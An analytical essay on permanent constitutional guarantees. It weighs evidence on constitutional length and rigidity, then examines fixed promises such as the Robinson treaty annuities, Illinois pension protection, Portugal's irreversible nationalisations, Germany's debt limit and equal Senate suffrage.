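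Drafters often add unamendable clauses after a war or dictatorship, when constitutions are fragile anyway, so it is hard to isolate the clauses' effect on how long a constitution lasts. Comparisons within one country would help. Some of the German states set up after the Second World War adopted unamendable clauses in 1946 and 1947 and others did not, so researchers could compare neighbours that had lived through the same events. But the federal constitution of 1949 helped to keep the western states' constitutions in place, so researchers would learn more about amendment and reinterpretation than about collapse.

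Temporary bans on amendment may offer the best test of whether rigidity shortens a constitution's life. Bolivia's constitution of 1828, for example, forbade any amendment until 1838. If a ban builds pressure for change, the risk of replacement should rise while the ban lasts and fall when it ends. Constitutions of the same age without a ban should show no such drop. Because the date a ban ends is fixed in advance, a country's general instability would not easily explain a sudden change in risk on that date.

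## Whether short, general constitutions cost less than long, detailed ones

People who propose permanent guarantees usually promise to keep the list short, which lowers the chance that one of them will go wrong. National constitutions vary enough in length for researchers to check whether countries with shorter ones do better. Ginsburg (2010), in *Constitutional Specificity, Unwritten Understandings and Constitutional Agreement*, counts 165 words in Bhutan's 1908 constitution and 117,820 in India's. The median in a sample of 501 constitutions is about 10,000 words.

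The best-known study, Tsebelis and Nardi's *A Long Constitution is a (Positively) Bad Constitution* (2014), compared the constitutions of OECD members, a group of mostly rich democracies. It found that longer constitutions had more demanding amendment procedures, yet countries amended them more often.

### What frequent amendment implies

In *When more is less*, Tsebelis and Nardi infer that long constitutions must contain provisions that harm almost everyone. Amending a constitution takes effort, and politicians will not spend it on trivial provisions such as the colours of the flag. When the procedure is demanding, they also need votes from their usual opponents. If enough opponents agree, the old provision was probably doing harm that an overwhelming majority could see. Promises such as a right to work are unlikely to cause this harm, because courts do not enforce them. It more likely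 comes from provisions that restrict what governments may do, and Tsebelis and Nardi give the example of the ban on privatising universities in Greece's 1975 constitution.

*Veto Player and the Greek Constitution, Part 2* (Tsebelis, Verfassungsblog, 2014) uses a seven-member parliament to show how far opinion must move before an amendment passes. Suppose the members want public debt capped at 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 per cent of output, the constitution caps it at 30, and an amendment needs five votes. Only four members want a higher cap, so the cap stays at 30. Then a crisis moves the third member to 35 and the top four to 80 or more. Five members now want to raise the cap, though the third will not let it go far above 35. If an amendment needed six votes, the member who still wants 20 would block any increase.

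A successful amendment is therefore good evidence that many people wanted to change a rule, but we can't safely conclude that an unamended rule is harmless. In the six-vote parliament, five of the seven members want a higher cap but can't pass an amendment. Tsebelis acknowledges that nobody has counted failed attempts to amend.

Frequent amendment is also weaker evidence of serious harm than it seems. A long constitution has more provisions that could need amending, even if each is as good as those in a short one. If every provision had a 1 per cent chance of needing a change in any year, a constitution with 20 provisions would need at least one change in 18 per cent of years, and one with 100 provisions in 63 per cent. This supports keeping the list of provisions short, but it does not suggest that detailed provisions are worse than general ones.

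Some countries also use amendments for ordinary policy. Brazil passed 62 in the first twenty years of its 1988 constitution, and the executive sponsored most of them to carry out its programme. A large majority may also want to remove a provision because it protects a small minority. By this inference, that would be evidence against the provision.

The claim that longer constitutions are harder to amend has not held up well either. In a correction to their article, Tsebelis and Nardi (2015) replaced a mistaken chart. The new chart adds each country's rigidity to its amendment frequency, and the total rises with length (*p* = 0.011, for 30 countries). They note that length is so closely related to amendment frequency that the total would rise even if longer constitutions were slightly easier to amend. Tsebelis later reported no relationship between length and rigidity in newer data. It still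 holds that countries with longer constitutions amend them more often.

### Income and corruption

Countries with longer constitutions are poorer and more corrupt on average. Tsebelis (2025), in *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length*, estimates the link with income for OECD members and for a wider set of democracies. The table converts those estimates into the difference in income per person associated with a constitution twice as long.

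| Other factors in the model | OECD countries | All democracies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% lower | 26% lower |
| Education, natural resources, trade and investment | 17% lower | 14% lower |
| The same factors and corruption | 3% lower | 2% lower |

The differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. In the 2014 article, the link with income remained after controlling for corruption, so the newer result is substantially weaker.

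How much this matters depends on why corruption and length go together. Tsebelis and Nardi write that interest groups may persuade drafters to put their privileges into the constitution, or that honest drafters who distrust politicians may write long constitutions to restrain them. In the second case, corruption comes first and may explain both the length and the poverty. But if long constitutions make corruption worse, controlling for corruption hides part of the harm they do. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations with data from a single year.

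Tsebelis finds a study of the American states by Adam Brown more convincing. Brown followed every state except Alabama for twenty years, during which some constitutions changed by thousands of words. Longer constitutions were associated with lower output per person, higher unemployment, more inequality and less innovative policy. Length helped to predict later economic results, but the reverse was not true, which makes it less likely that poverty causes long constitutions. A third factor could still drive both, but the states share a national government and much of their culture, so there are fewer possible factors than in a comparison of Mexico with Denmark. Brown found no link between length and corruption.

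### Time inconsistency

Tsebelis's more recent work asks whether countries amend more often than their own procedures would lead one to expect. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the person who made it will want to abandon it later. Tsebelis borrows the term for constitutions and measures it as

*time inconsistency* = actual amendment frequency − frequency expected from the constitution's rigidity

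Suppose a flexible country is expected to amend its constitution in 37 per cent of years and a rigid one in 7 per cent, but both do so in 27 per cent. The flexible country would score −10 percentage points and the rigid one +20. The rigid country's founders planned for stability, but their successors repeatedly overrode that plan.

Across 100 democracies, longer constitutions are more time-inconsistent, but length accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation. The link is not statistically significant in the 33 OECD countries, where Tsebelis expected the clearest result.

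A country can have a high score even if its people have not struggled against a bad rule. Tsebelis describes India as highly time-inconsistent, but also writes that amending its constitution is about as easy as passing an ordinary law. Indian politicians did not need an overwhelming majority, so their amendments are weak evidence that nearly everyone found the provisions harmful. In Mexico, the parties formed coalitions broad enough to make amending the constitution as easy as passing a law.

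### Longer constitutions and longer lives

Elkins and colleagues found that longer constitutions last slightly longer, although countries might be expected to discard them sooner if they were worse. The researchers had expected the opposite result, because a constitution that makes many specific commitments can obstruct a leader in more ways. The German constitution of 1871, for example, devoted 11 of its 78 articles to railways and telegraphs.

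In the full model, the longest constitution has a 74 per cent lower risk of ending than the shortest. If those extremes are India's constitution, at more than 115,000 words, and Bhutan's, at 165, an extra 10,000 words lowers the risk by about 11 per cent. But earlier research on the American states found that shorter constitutions lasted longer.

Detail might help a constitution last by giving more groups something in it to defend. But Ginsburg points out that negotiating detail takes careful drafting and hard bargaining, so groups that manage it may already get on well enough to keep a constitution going, whether or not it is detailed.

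These results are compatible with Tsebelis's. People can amend a long constitution every year, suffer from its restrictions in the meantime, and still keep it for a century because they can always change the provisions that harm them. Ginsburg and Melton credit India, Mexico and Brazil with avoiding harmful replacements in roughly this way. The survival model accounts for how easy a constitution is to amend, but not for how often people amend it.

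### Detail as a way to control officials

Tsebelis blames long constitutions on arrogant drafters who lock in too much. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, offer a more sympathetic explanation. They studied national and American state constitutions and found that most democracies now revise theirs frequently. In each region that moved away from rigid constitutions, drafters were trying to limit the discretion of the judges and officials who would apply the text, so they wrote specific instructions and updated them as circumstances changed.

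Long, flexible constitutions restrain a government differently from short, rigid ones. A short, rigid constitution leaves judges to decide what a past generation's broad principles require today, while a long, flexible one lets today's voters and legislators tell judges and officials what to do, and correct the text when somebody finds a way round it. Brown's history of the American states fits this account, because states adopted longer constitutions between 1870 and 1900, when people distrusted politicians.

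Tsebelis objects that Versteeg and Zackin measure entrenchment by how often countries amend their constitutions and ignore the formal procedure. On their measure, the two countries that amend in 27 per cent of years are equally flexible, though one has to overcome far more opposition each time. This is a good objection to the measure, but it weakens the historical argument less, since drafters may well have wanted specific texts and frequent updates however entrenchment is best measured. Neither side has answered whether the extra control over officials is worth the economic costs that Brown found.

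### Few subjects or vague wording

A constitution can be short because it covers few topics or because it settles little about each one, a distinction Ginsburg draws between scope and detail. A 10,000-word constitution could devote 200 words to each of 50 topics or 1,000 words to each of 10. Tsebelis argues that length mostly reflects detail, but his test is not very informative. Length is by definition the number of topics multiplied by the words per topic, so detail was bound to predict it. He also uses a constitution's age as a rough substitute for the number of topics.

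Even the number of words per topic is a poor guide to how precise a rule is. To show how wordy the Greek amendment procedure is, Tsebelis condenses it from 255 words to 29, but his version omits the five-year wait between revisions, so some of the words he cut had a purpose.

A thin guarantee can therefore be thin because it covers few subjects or because its wording is vague. Here is one rule written both ways:

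- Officials may not hold anyone for more than 48 hours without bringing them before a judge.
- Officials may not hold anyone for an unreasonable time without bringing them before a judge.

The two rules would age very differently, although both cover a single subject at almost the same length and researchers who count words would treat them as equally thin. Suppose a flood cuts off a province for a week. Under the first rule, officials must release suspects or break the constitution, while under the second a court can decide that a week was reasonable. The vague rule adapts easily because whoever interprets it decides what it means. But that also means a government facing mass protests could argue that three weeks was reasonable, and a friendly court might agree.

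Vague wording can also make a rule stricter than its drafters intended, as when Turkish courts used broad principles to ban political parties. The 48-hour limit is safer in this respect. It sets only a maximum, so if video links later allow a hearing within the hour, parliament can require one by ordinary law.

Precision also makes a rule easier to enforce. Ginsburg argues that a written constitution works partly by helping people agree on what counts as a violation, so that each can expect others to join in resisting it. Everybody can see at the forty-ninth hour that officials have broken the first rule, but under the second, people would have to agree on what is reasonable before they could act together.

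### A short text that nobody can amend

Dixon and Landau, in *Tiered Constitutional Design*, describe two standard models of a constitution, one short, abstract and rigid, like that of the United States, and the other long, detailed and flexible, like those of many American states. A short list of unamendable guarantees fits neither model, because even the American constitution can be amended, though with difficulty. Tsebelis's index also doesn't account for special protection of individual clauses. The studies of length therefore contain hardly any direct evidence about such a list.

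Amendment counts also cannot show whether short constitutions do less harm than long ones. Tsebelis, in *The Time Inconsistency of Long Constitutions*, argues that constitutions that are shorter and harder to amend are more likely to be time-consistent, meaning that they change less. A clause that nobody can lawfully amend should produce no amendments, and nobody would expect any, so its time inconsistency would be zero whether it banned slavery or protected it.

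Callais and Young (2021), in *Does rigidity matter?*, studied 19 cases in which a country adopted a constitution meaningfully more rigid than its last one, and compared economic growth afterwards with growth in similar countries. The effects were generally small and could have been chance. Excluding autocracies left 13 cases, in which the estimated effects were always negative but only sometimes statistically significant. These results are a reason to doubt that rigidity brings large economic benefits. But with so few cases, they are weak evidence of how much harm it does, and weaker still of the harm from a single rigid clause.

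The case for covering few subjects still holds up fairly well, and Tsebelis himself advises locking only rules that are widely accepted and unlikely to be overturned. But a short constitution can still contain a harmful rule. Drafters could state the Greek restriction on universities in one sentence, and it would be just as restrictive if the constitution contained nothing else.

Detail is much riskier in an unamendable text than in the constitutions Versteeg and Zackin describe, because the drafters of those constitutions expected to keep correcting them. Without amendments, a specific instruction stays in force even after it goes out of date. Vague wording reduces that risk but gives interpreters more power, and if they read a clause badly, nobody can amend it to overrule them.

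Drafters could make the principle permanent and leave the number of hours to a law that needs a supermajority to change. Lawmakers could then update the limit without changing the principle. The protection would be weaker, because a large enough majority could raise the limit to three weeks and claim that this was reasonable. Someone would still have to decide whether the new limit was consistent with the principle.

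## Permanent promises about money and property

Sums of money go out of date faster than other numbers in a permanent text. This section covers five promises about money and property. Rules in the United States and Canada name a sum in dollars or pounds, Illinois protects the pensions of its public workers, Portugal fixed a policy on state ownership, and Germany fixed one on government borrowing. Only Portugal's promise was formally unamendable. Most of the five are well known because they caused trouble, so they can show how such promises go wrong but not how often.

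### The twenty-dollar threshold

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, in force since 1791, preserves the right to a jury in common-law suits "where the value in controversy shall exceed twenty dollars". These suits are broadly private claims for money or property. Americans have never changed the figure. Twenty dollars in 1791 bought what several hundred dollars buy now, so inflation has extended the right to claims that the drafters thought too small for a jury. Federal courts pay jurors $50 a day, so a six-person jury would cost $300 in fees on the first day of a dispute over $21.

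The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in common-law suits over more than $20, but hardly anyone brings a federal case over so little. The amendment binds only federal courts, and people usually take small claims to state courts. Congress lets federal courts hear most ordinary disputes between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and a party who wants a jury has to ask for one. In Washington, DC, where Congress sets up the local courts, the US Supreme Court ruled in 1899 that claims of up to $300 could go to a justice of the peace first, as long as either side could then have a jury trial. Because of these ordinary laws about courts, the $20 threshold has caused almost no trouble, and nobody has had much reason to amend it.

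### Four dollars a year

When the fixed sum is a payment, inflation hurts the people who receive it. In 1850 the Anishinaabe of the northern shores of Lake Huron and Lake Superior ceded more than 100,000 square kilometres to the Crown, meaning the state in its dealings with Indigenous peoples. The two Robinson treaties left them reserves and hunting and fishing rights, and promised a lump sum and a perpetual annuity. The annuity was £600 a year under the Huron treaty and £500 under the Superior treaty, or about $1.70 and $1.60 per person. The treaties are not part of Canada's constitution, though it has protected treaty rights since 1982.

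Earlier treaties had paid about $10 per person. The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024), explains that the government was short of money in 1850 and thought the land nearly worthless. Its negotiator, William Robinson, therefore offered a smaller annuity and promised to increase it if the land produced enough for the government to do so without loss. Each person's payment was not to exceed £1, then about $4, "or such further sum as Her Majesty may be graciously pleased to order".

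After years of petitions from the chiefs, the government raised the annuity to $4 in 1875. It also accepted that it owed arrears, but Canada, Ontario and Quebec argued about which of them should pay, and payments began only in 1903. The annuity has not increased since 1875, although the territory went on to support mines, forestry and hydroelectricity.

About 43,500 people were entitled to the annuities in 2017, so at $4 each the two treaties cost less than $175,000 a year. This permanent guarantee stayed cheap for the government because the payments lost almost all their value. If prices rose by an average of 2 per cent a year, $4 in 2024 would buy what about 21 cents bought in 1875.

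The Anishinaabe bore that loss and had little power to contest it for most of the period. Most First Nations people could not vote in federal elections until 1960. From 1927 to 1951, federal law also forbade anyone to raise money for their legal claims without the government's permission.

The Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Huron nations in 2014. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Canada and Ontario no longer denied that they had broken the treaties. The court ruled unanimously that the Crown must increase the annuity up to $4 when it can afford to. The Crown has discretion over any amount above $4, but it must decide honourably and must consider from time to time whether it can pay more, which it had not done since 1875.

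The Huron nations had already agreed to accept $10 billion for past breaches, half from Canada and half from Ontario. For the Superior nations, the court ordered the Crown to negotiate, and to set an amount itself if negotiations failed. Canada and Ontario together offered $3 billion, the Superior nations asked for $35.7 billion, and after negotiations failed the Crown set the compensation at $3.6 billion. In February 2026 the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, in *Red Rock First Nation v. Canada (Attorney General)*, upheld that figure as within the range of honourable results. The two amounts total $13.6 billion, which would have paid the frozen annuities for about 78,000 years.

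The dispute over the amount shows how hard it is to repair a promise this late. Ontario's experts first calculated that the Superior territory had cost the Crown $4.2 billion more than it brought in. Ontario later revised this loss to a gain of $2.7 billion. Canada used a figure of $11.2 billion, and the Superior nations had argued at trial for $56.9 billion. Canada had adopted the Superior nations' estimate of past revenue, and much of the gap between their two figures comes from the interest rate, which was 5.3 per cent in Canada's calculation and 7.2 per cent in the Superior nations'. Over ninety years, a sum grows to about five times as much at the higher rate as at the lower one.

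The negotiators had foreseen that the land might become valuable, but the treaties' weakness was that they set no deadline for anyone to act on it. The treaties had a clear test for reducing the annuity, which was whether the population had fallen below two-thirds of its 1850 level, but they left increases above $4 to the Crown's graciousness. A fixed date for review, like the one New Hampshire adopted for its constitution in 1784, would have forced the government to decide every few years whether to raise the annuity.

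Ontario argued at trial that the treaties contained an implied adjustment for inflation. The judge disagreed, because the promise to increase the annuity was meant to deal with such changes. An inflation adjustment would have been far cheaper for the government than a payment that reflected the land's wealth. At 2 per cent annual inflation, the $4 annuity would have grown to about $76 by 2024, for a total of about $3.3 million a year across all recipients.

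First Nations with later treaties may have a weaker case, since most Canadian treaties simply set a fixed annuity. McCarthy Tétrault's *Treaty 1 Annuity Claim*, a page by one of the law firms acting for the claimants, describes a payment of $5 a head that has not changed since 1875. The claimants want a court to declare that the Crown must maintain the payment's real value. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, says the trial ended in February 2026 and the court has yet to rule. LarongeNOW's *Federal government declines to negotiate Treaty annuity payments* (2026) reports that the federal government has decided it has no lawful obligation to raise the $5 annuity paid to one band under Treaty 6.

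### Pensions that can rise but not fall

The Illinois constitution of 1970 protects public pension benefits without naming a sum. It makes membership of a public pension scheme a contract, "the benefits of which shall not be diminished or impaired". The clause can be amended with a three-fifths vote in each chamber of the legislature and the approval of the voters.

The Illinois legislature had been paying too little into the pension funds for decades. One of the clause's sponsors told the constitutional convention that the shortfall had grown from $359 million to almost $2.5 billion in 22 years. He had taken the wording from New York's constitution, and hoped that a legislature unable to cut pensions would start saving for them, as New York's had. But according to the Illinois Supreme Court in *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015), the drafters protected the benefits without dictating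 how much the state must set aside.

Because the clause forbids only reductions, any improvement becomes permanent for the workers who receive it. In 1989 the legislature changed the yearly 3 per cent increase for retired workers from simple to compound. For a pension that starts at $20,000 a year, compounding adds about $6,900 to the annual payment after 25 years of retirement. The legislature made the change by ordinary law, but no later legislature could reverse it for existing members. The increase stays at 3 per cent regardless of inflation, so pensions gain purchasing power when inflation is below that rate and lose it when inflation is above it.

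By 2013 the five state funds had a shortfall of nearly $100 billion. The legislature passed a law that delayed retirement for younger members, limited the salary that counted towards a pension and reduced yearly pension increases. The law did not change judges' pensions, though the judges' fund was among the worst financed. A sponsor said the law would cut the shortfall by $21.4 billion.

The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in May 2015. The state had argued that its general power to protect the public welfare let it override the clause in a crisis, but the court refused to add an exception that the drafters had not written. In *Pension Protection in the Illinois Supreme Court*, Skeel (2015) was most surprised by the ruling's breadth, which suggested that the state could never reduce the pensions of current or retired workers, however bad its finances became. The court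 had already held in *Kanerva v. Weems* (2014) that the clause covers the state's subsidy for retired workers' health insurance.

The court went further in a case about Chicago, which *Illinois Public Pensions* (Madiar, 2016) discusses alongside the 2015 ruling. The city argued that its cuts would leave workers better off overall because they came with new money for funds that would otherwise run out. The judges answered that members were already entitled to their full pensions, whether or not the funds had the money. The court still allowed workers to give up benefits voluntarily in exchange for something else.

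### How much of the debt comes from the clause

By June 2024 the shortfall had reached about $144 billion, and the funds held roughly 46 per cent of what they needed. The state pays more than $10 billion a year into them, mostly to cover past shortfalls. Missed payments, rather than the rigid clause, appear to account for most of the debt.

Illinois's state pension funds held 41.8 per cent of what they needed just before the 1970 constitution and 41.1 per cent in 2013. A 1917 report to the legislature had already warned of a coming crisis. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the shortfall grew by $57 billion between 1996 and 2010, mainly because of low state contributions, with investment losses and changes in benefits contributing less.

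The best comparison is the Illinois Municipal Retirement Fund, which covers many local government workers. The same clause protects its members, and it invests in the same markets, but local governments must pay in the amount its actuaries calculate. In 2013 it held 96.7 per cent of what it needed.

When a state skips a pension contribution, the shortfall grows over time because the state also loses the returns that money would have earned. If investments return 7 per cent a year, the state can cover a $100 pension payment due in thirty years by saving about $13 today. If it saves only half of that, it will still owe $100 when the payment falls due but will have only about $50.

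The benefit cuts would have saved the state $21.4 billion, about a fifth of the shortfall at the time, which is a rough measure of the clause's own effect in 2015. The ruling cost the state that money, but the workers and pensioners who kept their benefits gained about as much. The net harm to Illinois is smaller and much harder to estimate. It includes the effects of the taxes and spending cuts needed to find the money, and the higher interest the state pays on its bonds.

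These comparisons cannot rule out that the clause also made the missed payments more likely. Workers whose pensions are guaranteed no matter how much money is in the fund have less reason to insist that the legislature pay into it. New York's legislators responded to nearly the same wording by financing their funds properly, which suggests that any effect depends on local politics.

Later taxpayers, people who use public services and newer workers bear much of the cost. The state gives lower pensions to anyone who joined after the start of 2011, and the clause protects those workers' benefits only at the lower level. Since 2018 the state has also offered some members a lump sum in exchange for smaller yearly pension increases. The lump sum is 70 per cent of the estimated value of what they give up, so the state saves money without breaking the clause.

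Amending the clause would be difficult and might not help much. In 2012 a milder amendment, which would only have made it harder to increase pensions, failed because it won about 56 per cent of the votes cast on the question and needed 60 per cent. Even if voters repealed the clause, workers could still sue over pensions they had already earned, because the US Constitution forbids states to impair contracts.

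### Portugal's irreversible nationalisations

The drafters of Portugal's 1976 constitution tried to make an economic policy permanent. A revolution on 25 April 1974 had ended nearly half a century of dictatorship, and over the next two years governments nationalised the banks, the insurance companies and most heavy industry. Article 83 called these nationalisations "irreversible conquests of the working classes". Article 290 listed principles that every future amendment had to respect, including collective ownership of the main means of production, land and natural resources. The list is now in Article 288, which *Measuring Procedural and Substantial Amendment Rules* (Garoupa and Botelho, 2021) calls the longest unamendable clause in the world.

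Support for the policy faded quickly. Portugal borrowed from the International Monetary Fund in 1978 and again in 1983, voters moved towards the centre, and the country was preparing to join the European Communities. According to doc.surf's *Constitution of Portugal*, an online history, politicians were ignoring many of the constitution's economic provisions by the early 1980s. In 1983 the government opened banking and insurance to new private companies. This ended the nationalised firms' monopoly but kept them in public hands. A 1988 law allowed the state to sell up to 49 per cent of the firms it owned.

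Selling a majority stake required an amendment, which needed a two-thirds vote in parliament. The centre-right parties and the Socialists had agreed on political reforms in 1982 but not on removing the economic commitments, and the constitution then normally required a five-year wait before the next revision. In the 1987 election the Social Democrats, a centre-right party despite their name, won 148 of the 250 seats, 19 short of the 167 votes they needed. The Socialists had 60 seats. The two parties reached a deal in 1988 and passed the amendment in 1989.

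The amendment removed the declaration that the nationalisations were irreversible. It also rewrote the list of unamendable principles, which now protects the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership. Constitute Project's *Portugal 1976 (rev. 2005)*, an English text of the constitution, shows how little the founders' language now constrains policy. The preamble still refers to opening "a path towards a socialist society", while Article 293 sets out rules for selling property the state took over after April 1974.

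### Amending the protection first

Portuguese lawyers disagreed about whether parliament could lawfully do this. Those who thought it could argued that Article 290 did not protect itself, so parliament could first amend that article and then change the rules it had protected. Roznai finds that this two-step route, often called double amendment, is open under most unamendable clauses. The same lawyers also argued that the 1976 drafters were an elected assembly like any other, with no better claim than their successors to decide economic policy for ever.

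Opponents replied that this reading makes the protection pointless, because if the majority that can amend everything else can also delete the list, the listed principles are no safer than the rest of the constitution. They argued that a ban on changing a rule must therefore include an implied ban on removing the ban.

That reply leaves out the warning and delay that a protective list can provide under double amendment. If politicians have to remove the protection in one vote and the rule in another, voters see the change coming and may get an election in between. Albert's proposal for two votes five years apart relies on the same benefit. But the Portuguese parliament changed both the protection and the rule in a single constitutional law, so there was no delay.

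Double amendment works the same way whatever the list protects. Portugal used it to drop an economic policy that most of its politicians no longer wanted, but a parliament could use the same steps to abolish judicial independence, which is also on the list. If the list itself had been unamendable, it would have stopped such a parliament, but it would also have prevented Portugal from reversing the nationalisations.

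The cost of thirteen years of irreversible nationalisation is hard to estimate. Taxpayers covered the losses of state firms, and customers had less choice until private competitors returned, but the oil shocks and the upheaval of the revolution also damaged the economy. Many workers meanwhile kept jobs that private owners might have cut. How much of the delay came from the unamendable list is also unclear. The Social Democrats needed Socialist votes for any amendment, and once they had those votes, the change passed despite the list. The ordinary two-thirds rule alone might have delayed it for just as long.

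### Germany's debt limit

Germany, by comparison, wrote a fixed borrowing policy into its constitution but left it open to amendment. Parliament added the debt limit in 2009, after the financial crisis had pushed up borrowing. Apart from adjustments for the business cycle, the federal government may borrow no more than 0.35 per cent of Germany's yearly output, and the original rule allowed the states no borrowing. Parliament can suspend the limit in a natural disaster or another emergency outside the government's control. Amending the limit takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and Germany's eternity clause does not cover it.

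Government debt fell from about 80 per cent of output in 2010 to a little over 60 per cent in 2024. Critics blame the limit for worn-out railways and bridges. In 2024 two research institutes, one close to employers and the other to trade unions, jointly estimated that the country needed about €600 billion of extra public investment over ten years. But the federal government ran surpluses or balanced budgets from 2014 to 2019, when it could have invested more without breaching the limit, so political priorities and slow planning must explain part of the neglect. If the limit did delay useful investment, it harmed people who rely on public services, while taxpayers benefited from lower interest payments.

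The limit became harder to keep after 2020. Parliament suspended it during the pandemic and the energy crisis. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, parliament amended the constitution to allow €100 billion of borrowing for the armed forces. The government also tried to move €60 billion of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund, but the Constitutional Court blocked the transfer in November 2023. A year later, the governing coalition broke up in a dispute over the budget.

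The election of February 2025 made an amendment urgent. In the new parliament, two parties opposed to the planned changes, the far-right AfD and the Left, would hold 216 of the 630 seats, just enough to block a two-thirds majority. Friedrich Merz, whose party had won the election after campaigning to keep the limit, therefore turned to the outgoing parliament, which was still in office. It passed the amendment on 18 March, and the states' chamber approved it three days later.

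The amendment exempts most defence spending above 1 per cent of output from the borrowing limit, allows the states together to borrow 0.35 per cent of output, and creates a €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate policy. The Greens, whose votes Merz needed, secured €100 billion of the fund for climate measures. Over twelve years, the fund allows about €42 billion of borrowing a year, nearly three times what the basic limit allowed the federal government to borrow in 2024.

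Germany changed the rule substantially within sixteen years of adopting it, and kept the rest of its constitution. But the process contributed to the fall of a government, and many voters resented that a parliament they had just replaced made such a decision. People who value the limit as a commitment can fairly say that it gave way as soon as the main parties wanted it to. An unamendable limit would have been more credible to lenders, but it would have forced the government either to cut other spending to pay for defence or to declare one emergency after another.

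### What the form of a promise changes

The costs of these promises fell on different people largely because of what each one fixed.

| What the text fixes | Effect of time | Who tends to lose | How people escaped or adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment in money | Inflation shrinks the payment | Recipients | Lawsuits and settlements |
| A threshold in money | Inflation widens the right | Courts and opposing parties | Ordinary laws about courts |
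| A level of benefit | The cost builds up if nobody saves for it | Later taxpayers and new workers | Worse terms for newcomers, voluntary buyouts |
| A policy | The cost depends on whether the policy still suits the country | People who would gain from a different policy | Workarounds, then amendment |

The time it took to change the rules also varied widely. Portugal needed 13 years and Germany 16, while the Anishinaabe waited about a century and a half for compensation. Governments wanted to escape the Portuguese and German rules, and they had the lawyers and most of the votes. The frozen annuity harmed a small group that the government could ignore, and it saved the government money every year. A rule that harms people in power probably gets corrected sooner than one that harms people without it, though so few cases can only suggest this.

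If so, a guarantee's share of the budget is a poor sign of whether it is working. The annuity would have been affordable by any test from 1875 onwards. A better test would also measure what recipients can still buy with it. Indexing can preserve that purchasing power, though the choice of index affects how much recipients share in later growth.

Drafters who want a payment to keep pace with a country's wealth also need to decide who will calculate it. The Robinson treaties tied the annuity to what the land produced, but the government kept no running account of that production. Experts later had to reconstruct revenue and expenses back to 1850, and the public accounts after 1945 were too general to show which costs belonged to the territory. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice attributed all these data problems to the Crown's breach of the treaty. Regular published accounts would have let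 the Anishinaabe see what they were owed while the amounts were still small.

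## Permanent clauses about who holds power

The Anishinaabe could do little about their frozen annuity because other people controlled the money. People who benefit from clauses about votes, offices and vetoes can often use the power those clauses give them to keep the clauses in place. Suteu describes unamendable clauses written during political transitions as guarantees of the deal behind the new constitution, and much of that deal is usually about who will govern. The United States, Honduras and Cyprus all tried to make part of such a deal permanent.

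### Two senators for every state

Under Article V of the US Constitution, no state can lose its "equal suffrage in the Senate" without its consent. Every state has two senators, whatever its population. No state has agreed to have fewer votes than the others.

A dispute over whether states should have equal votes nearly broke up the convention that wrote the Constitution in 1787. Delegates from large states thought it unfair to give Delaware as much power as Virginia, while small states feared that their neighbours would swallow them. The National Park Service quotes Gunning Bedford of Delaware warning that if the large states dissolved the existing confederation, the small ones would "find some foreign ally". According to the National Park Service's *Equal votes in the Senate?*, five states voted for equal votes two days later, five voted against, and Georgia's delegates split. A committee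 then worked out a compromise that based seats in the House of Representatives on population and gave states equal votes in the Senate.

The convention added the permanent protection more than two months later. On 15 September Roger Sherman of Connecticut said he feared that three-quarters of the states might abolish a state or take away its equality in the Senate. He proposed that no state should lose its equal vote, or control of its internal affairs, without its consent. Madison's *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787* records his objection that every state would then insist on a special condition. Sherman lost by eight states to three. He next moved to delete the whole amendment procedure, and lost again. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania then proposed the Senate guarantee by itself, and the convention accepted it without debate because of the "circulating murmurs of the small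 States".

The states' populations have since grown much further apart. The figures in the first row for 1790 come from Teaching American History's *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census*, and the latest figures, for 2020, come from the Census Bureau (2021).

| Measure | 1790 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Largest state | Virginia, 747,610 | California, 39,538,223 |
| Smallest state | Delaware, 59,096 | Wyoming, 576,851 |
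| Ratio of largest to smallest | 12.7 | 68.5 |
| Smallest share of the population whose states elect a Senate majority | About 30% | Under 20% |
| States with fewer people than the average state | 7 of the original 13 | 33 of 50 |

Virginia's total leaves out Kentucky, which was still part of the state, but includes 292,627 enslaved people. Among free people alone, the ratio was about 9. The ratio also exaggerates the change, because it compares only the two most extreme states. *Senate Democracy* (2018) gives a better measure, the share of the population needed for a Senate majority. That share has fallen by about a third or more, whereas the ratio has grown more than fivefold.

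### What unequal representation changes

States with more members of Congress per person get more federal money per person. Clemens and Veuger (2021), in *Politics and the Distribution of Federal Funds*, studied about $900 billion of pandemic aid to state and local governments. Each additional senator or representative per million residents was associated with an extra $670 of aid per resident, about a quarter of the national average. One member per million is roughly the difference between Montana, which had three members of Congress for a million people, and Arkansas, which had six for three million.

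If the same relationship holds at the extremes, Wyoming received about $2,550 more per resident than it would have with California's level of representation. The advantage came mainly from general relief, which Congress distributed through formulas that guaranteed each state a minimum. Need does not seem to explain it, because the estimate barely changed when Clemens and Veuger allowed for lost tax revenue and unemployment. But they counted House seats as well as Senate seats, and House seats also slightly favour the smallest states. For one of the four relief laws, the difference could have been due to chance.

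This advantage is large for the people who receive it but takes little from everyone else. Wyoming has so few residents that an extra $2,550 each comes to about $1.5 billion, less than 0.2 per cent of the aid.

The effect on legislation may matter more. Johnson and Miller (2022), in *The Conservative Policy Bias of US Senate Malapportionment*, recalculated 804 important Senate votes from 1961 to 2019 as if each state had one senator and the other fifty were distributed by population. When Pennsylvania would have had four senators, for example, they counted each of its two real senators' votes twice. The new weights reversed 138 results, or 17 per cent.

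The reversals mostly favoured Democrats. Where the president's position was known, about 90 per cent of the reversals under Republican presidents went against that position, while about 70 per cent of those under Democratic presidents supported it. Seven of 36 nominations would have failed. Republican presidents made all seven, including those of Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court.

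These were among the most contested votes, so the proportion reversed across all Senate business would be much lower. Senators and parties would also behave differently under other rules, as Johnson and Miller acknowledge. But their imaginary Senate still favours small states, so a fully proportional one might have reversed more votes.

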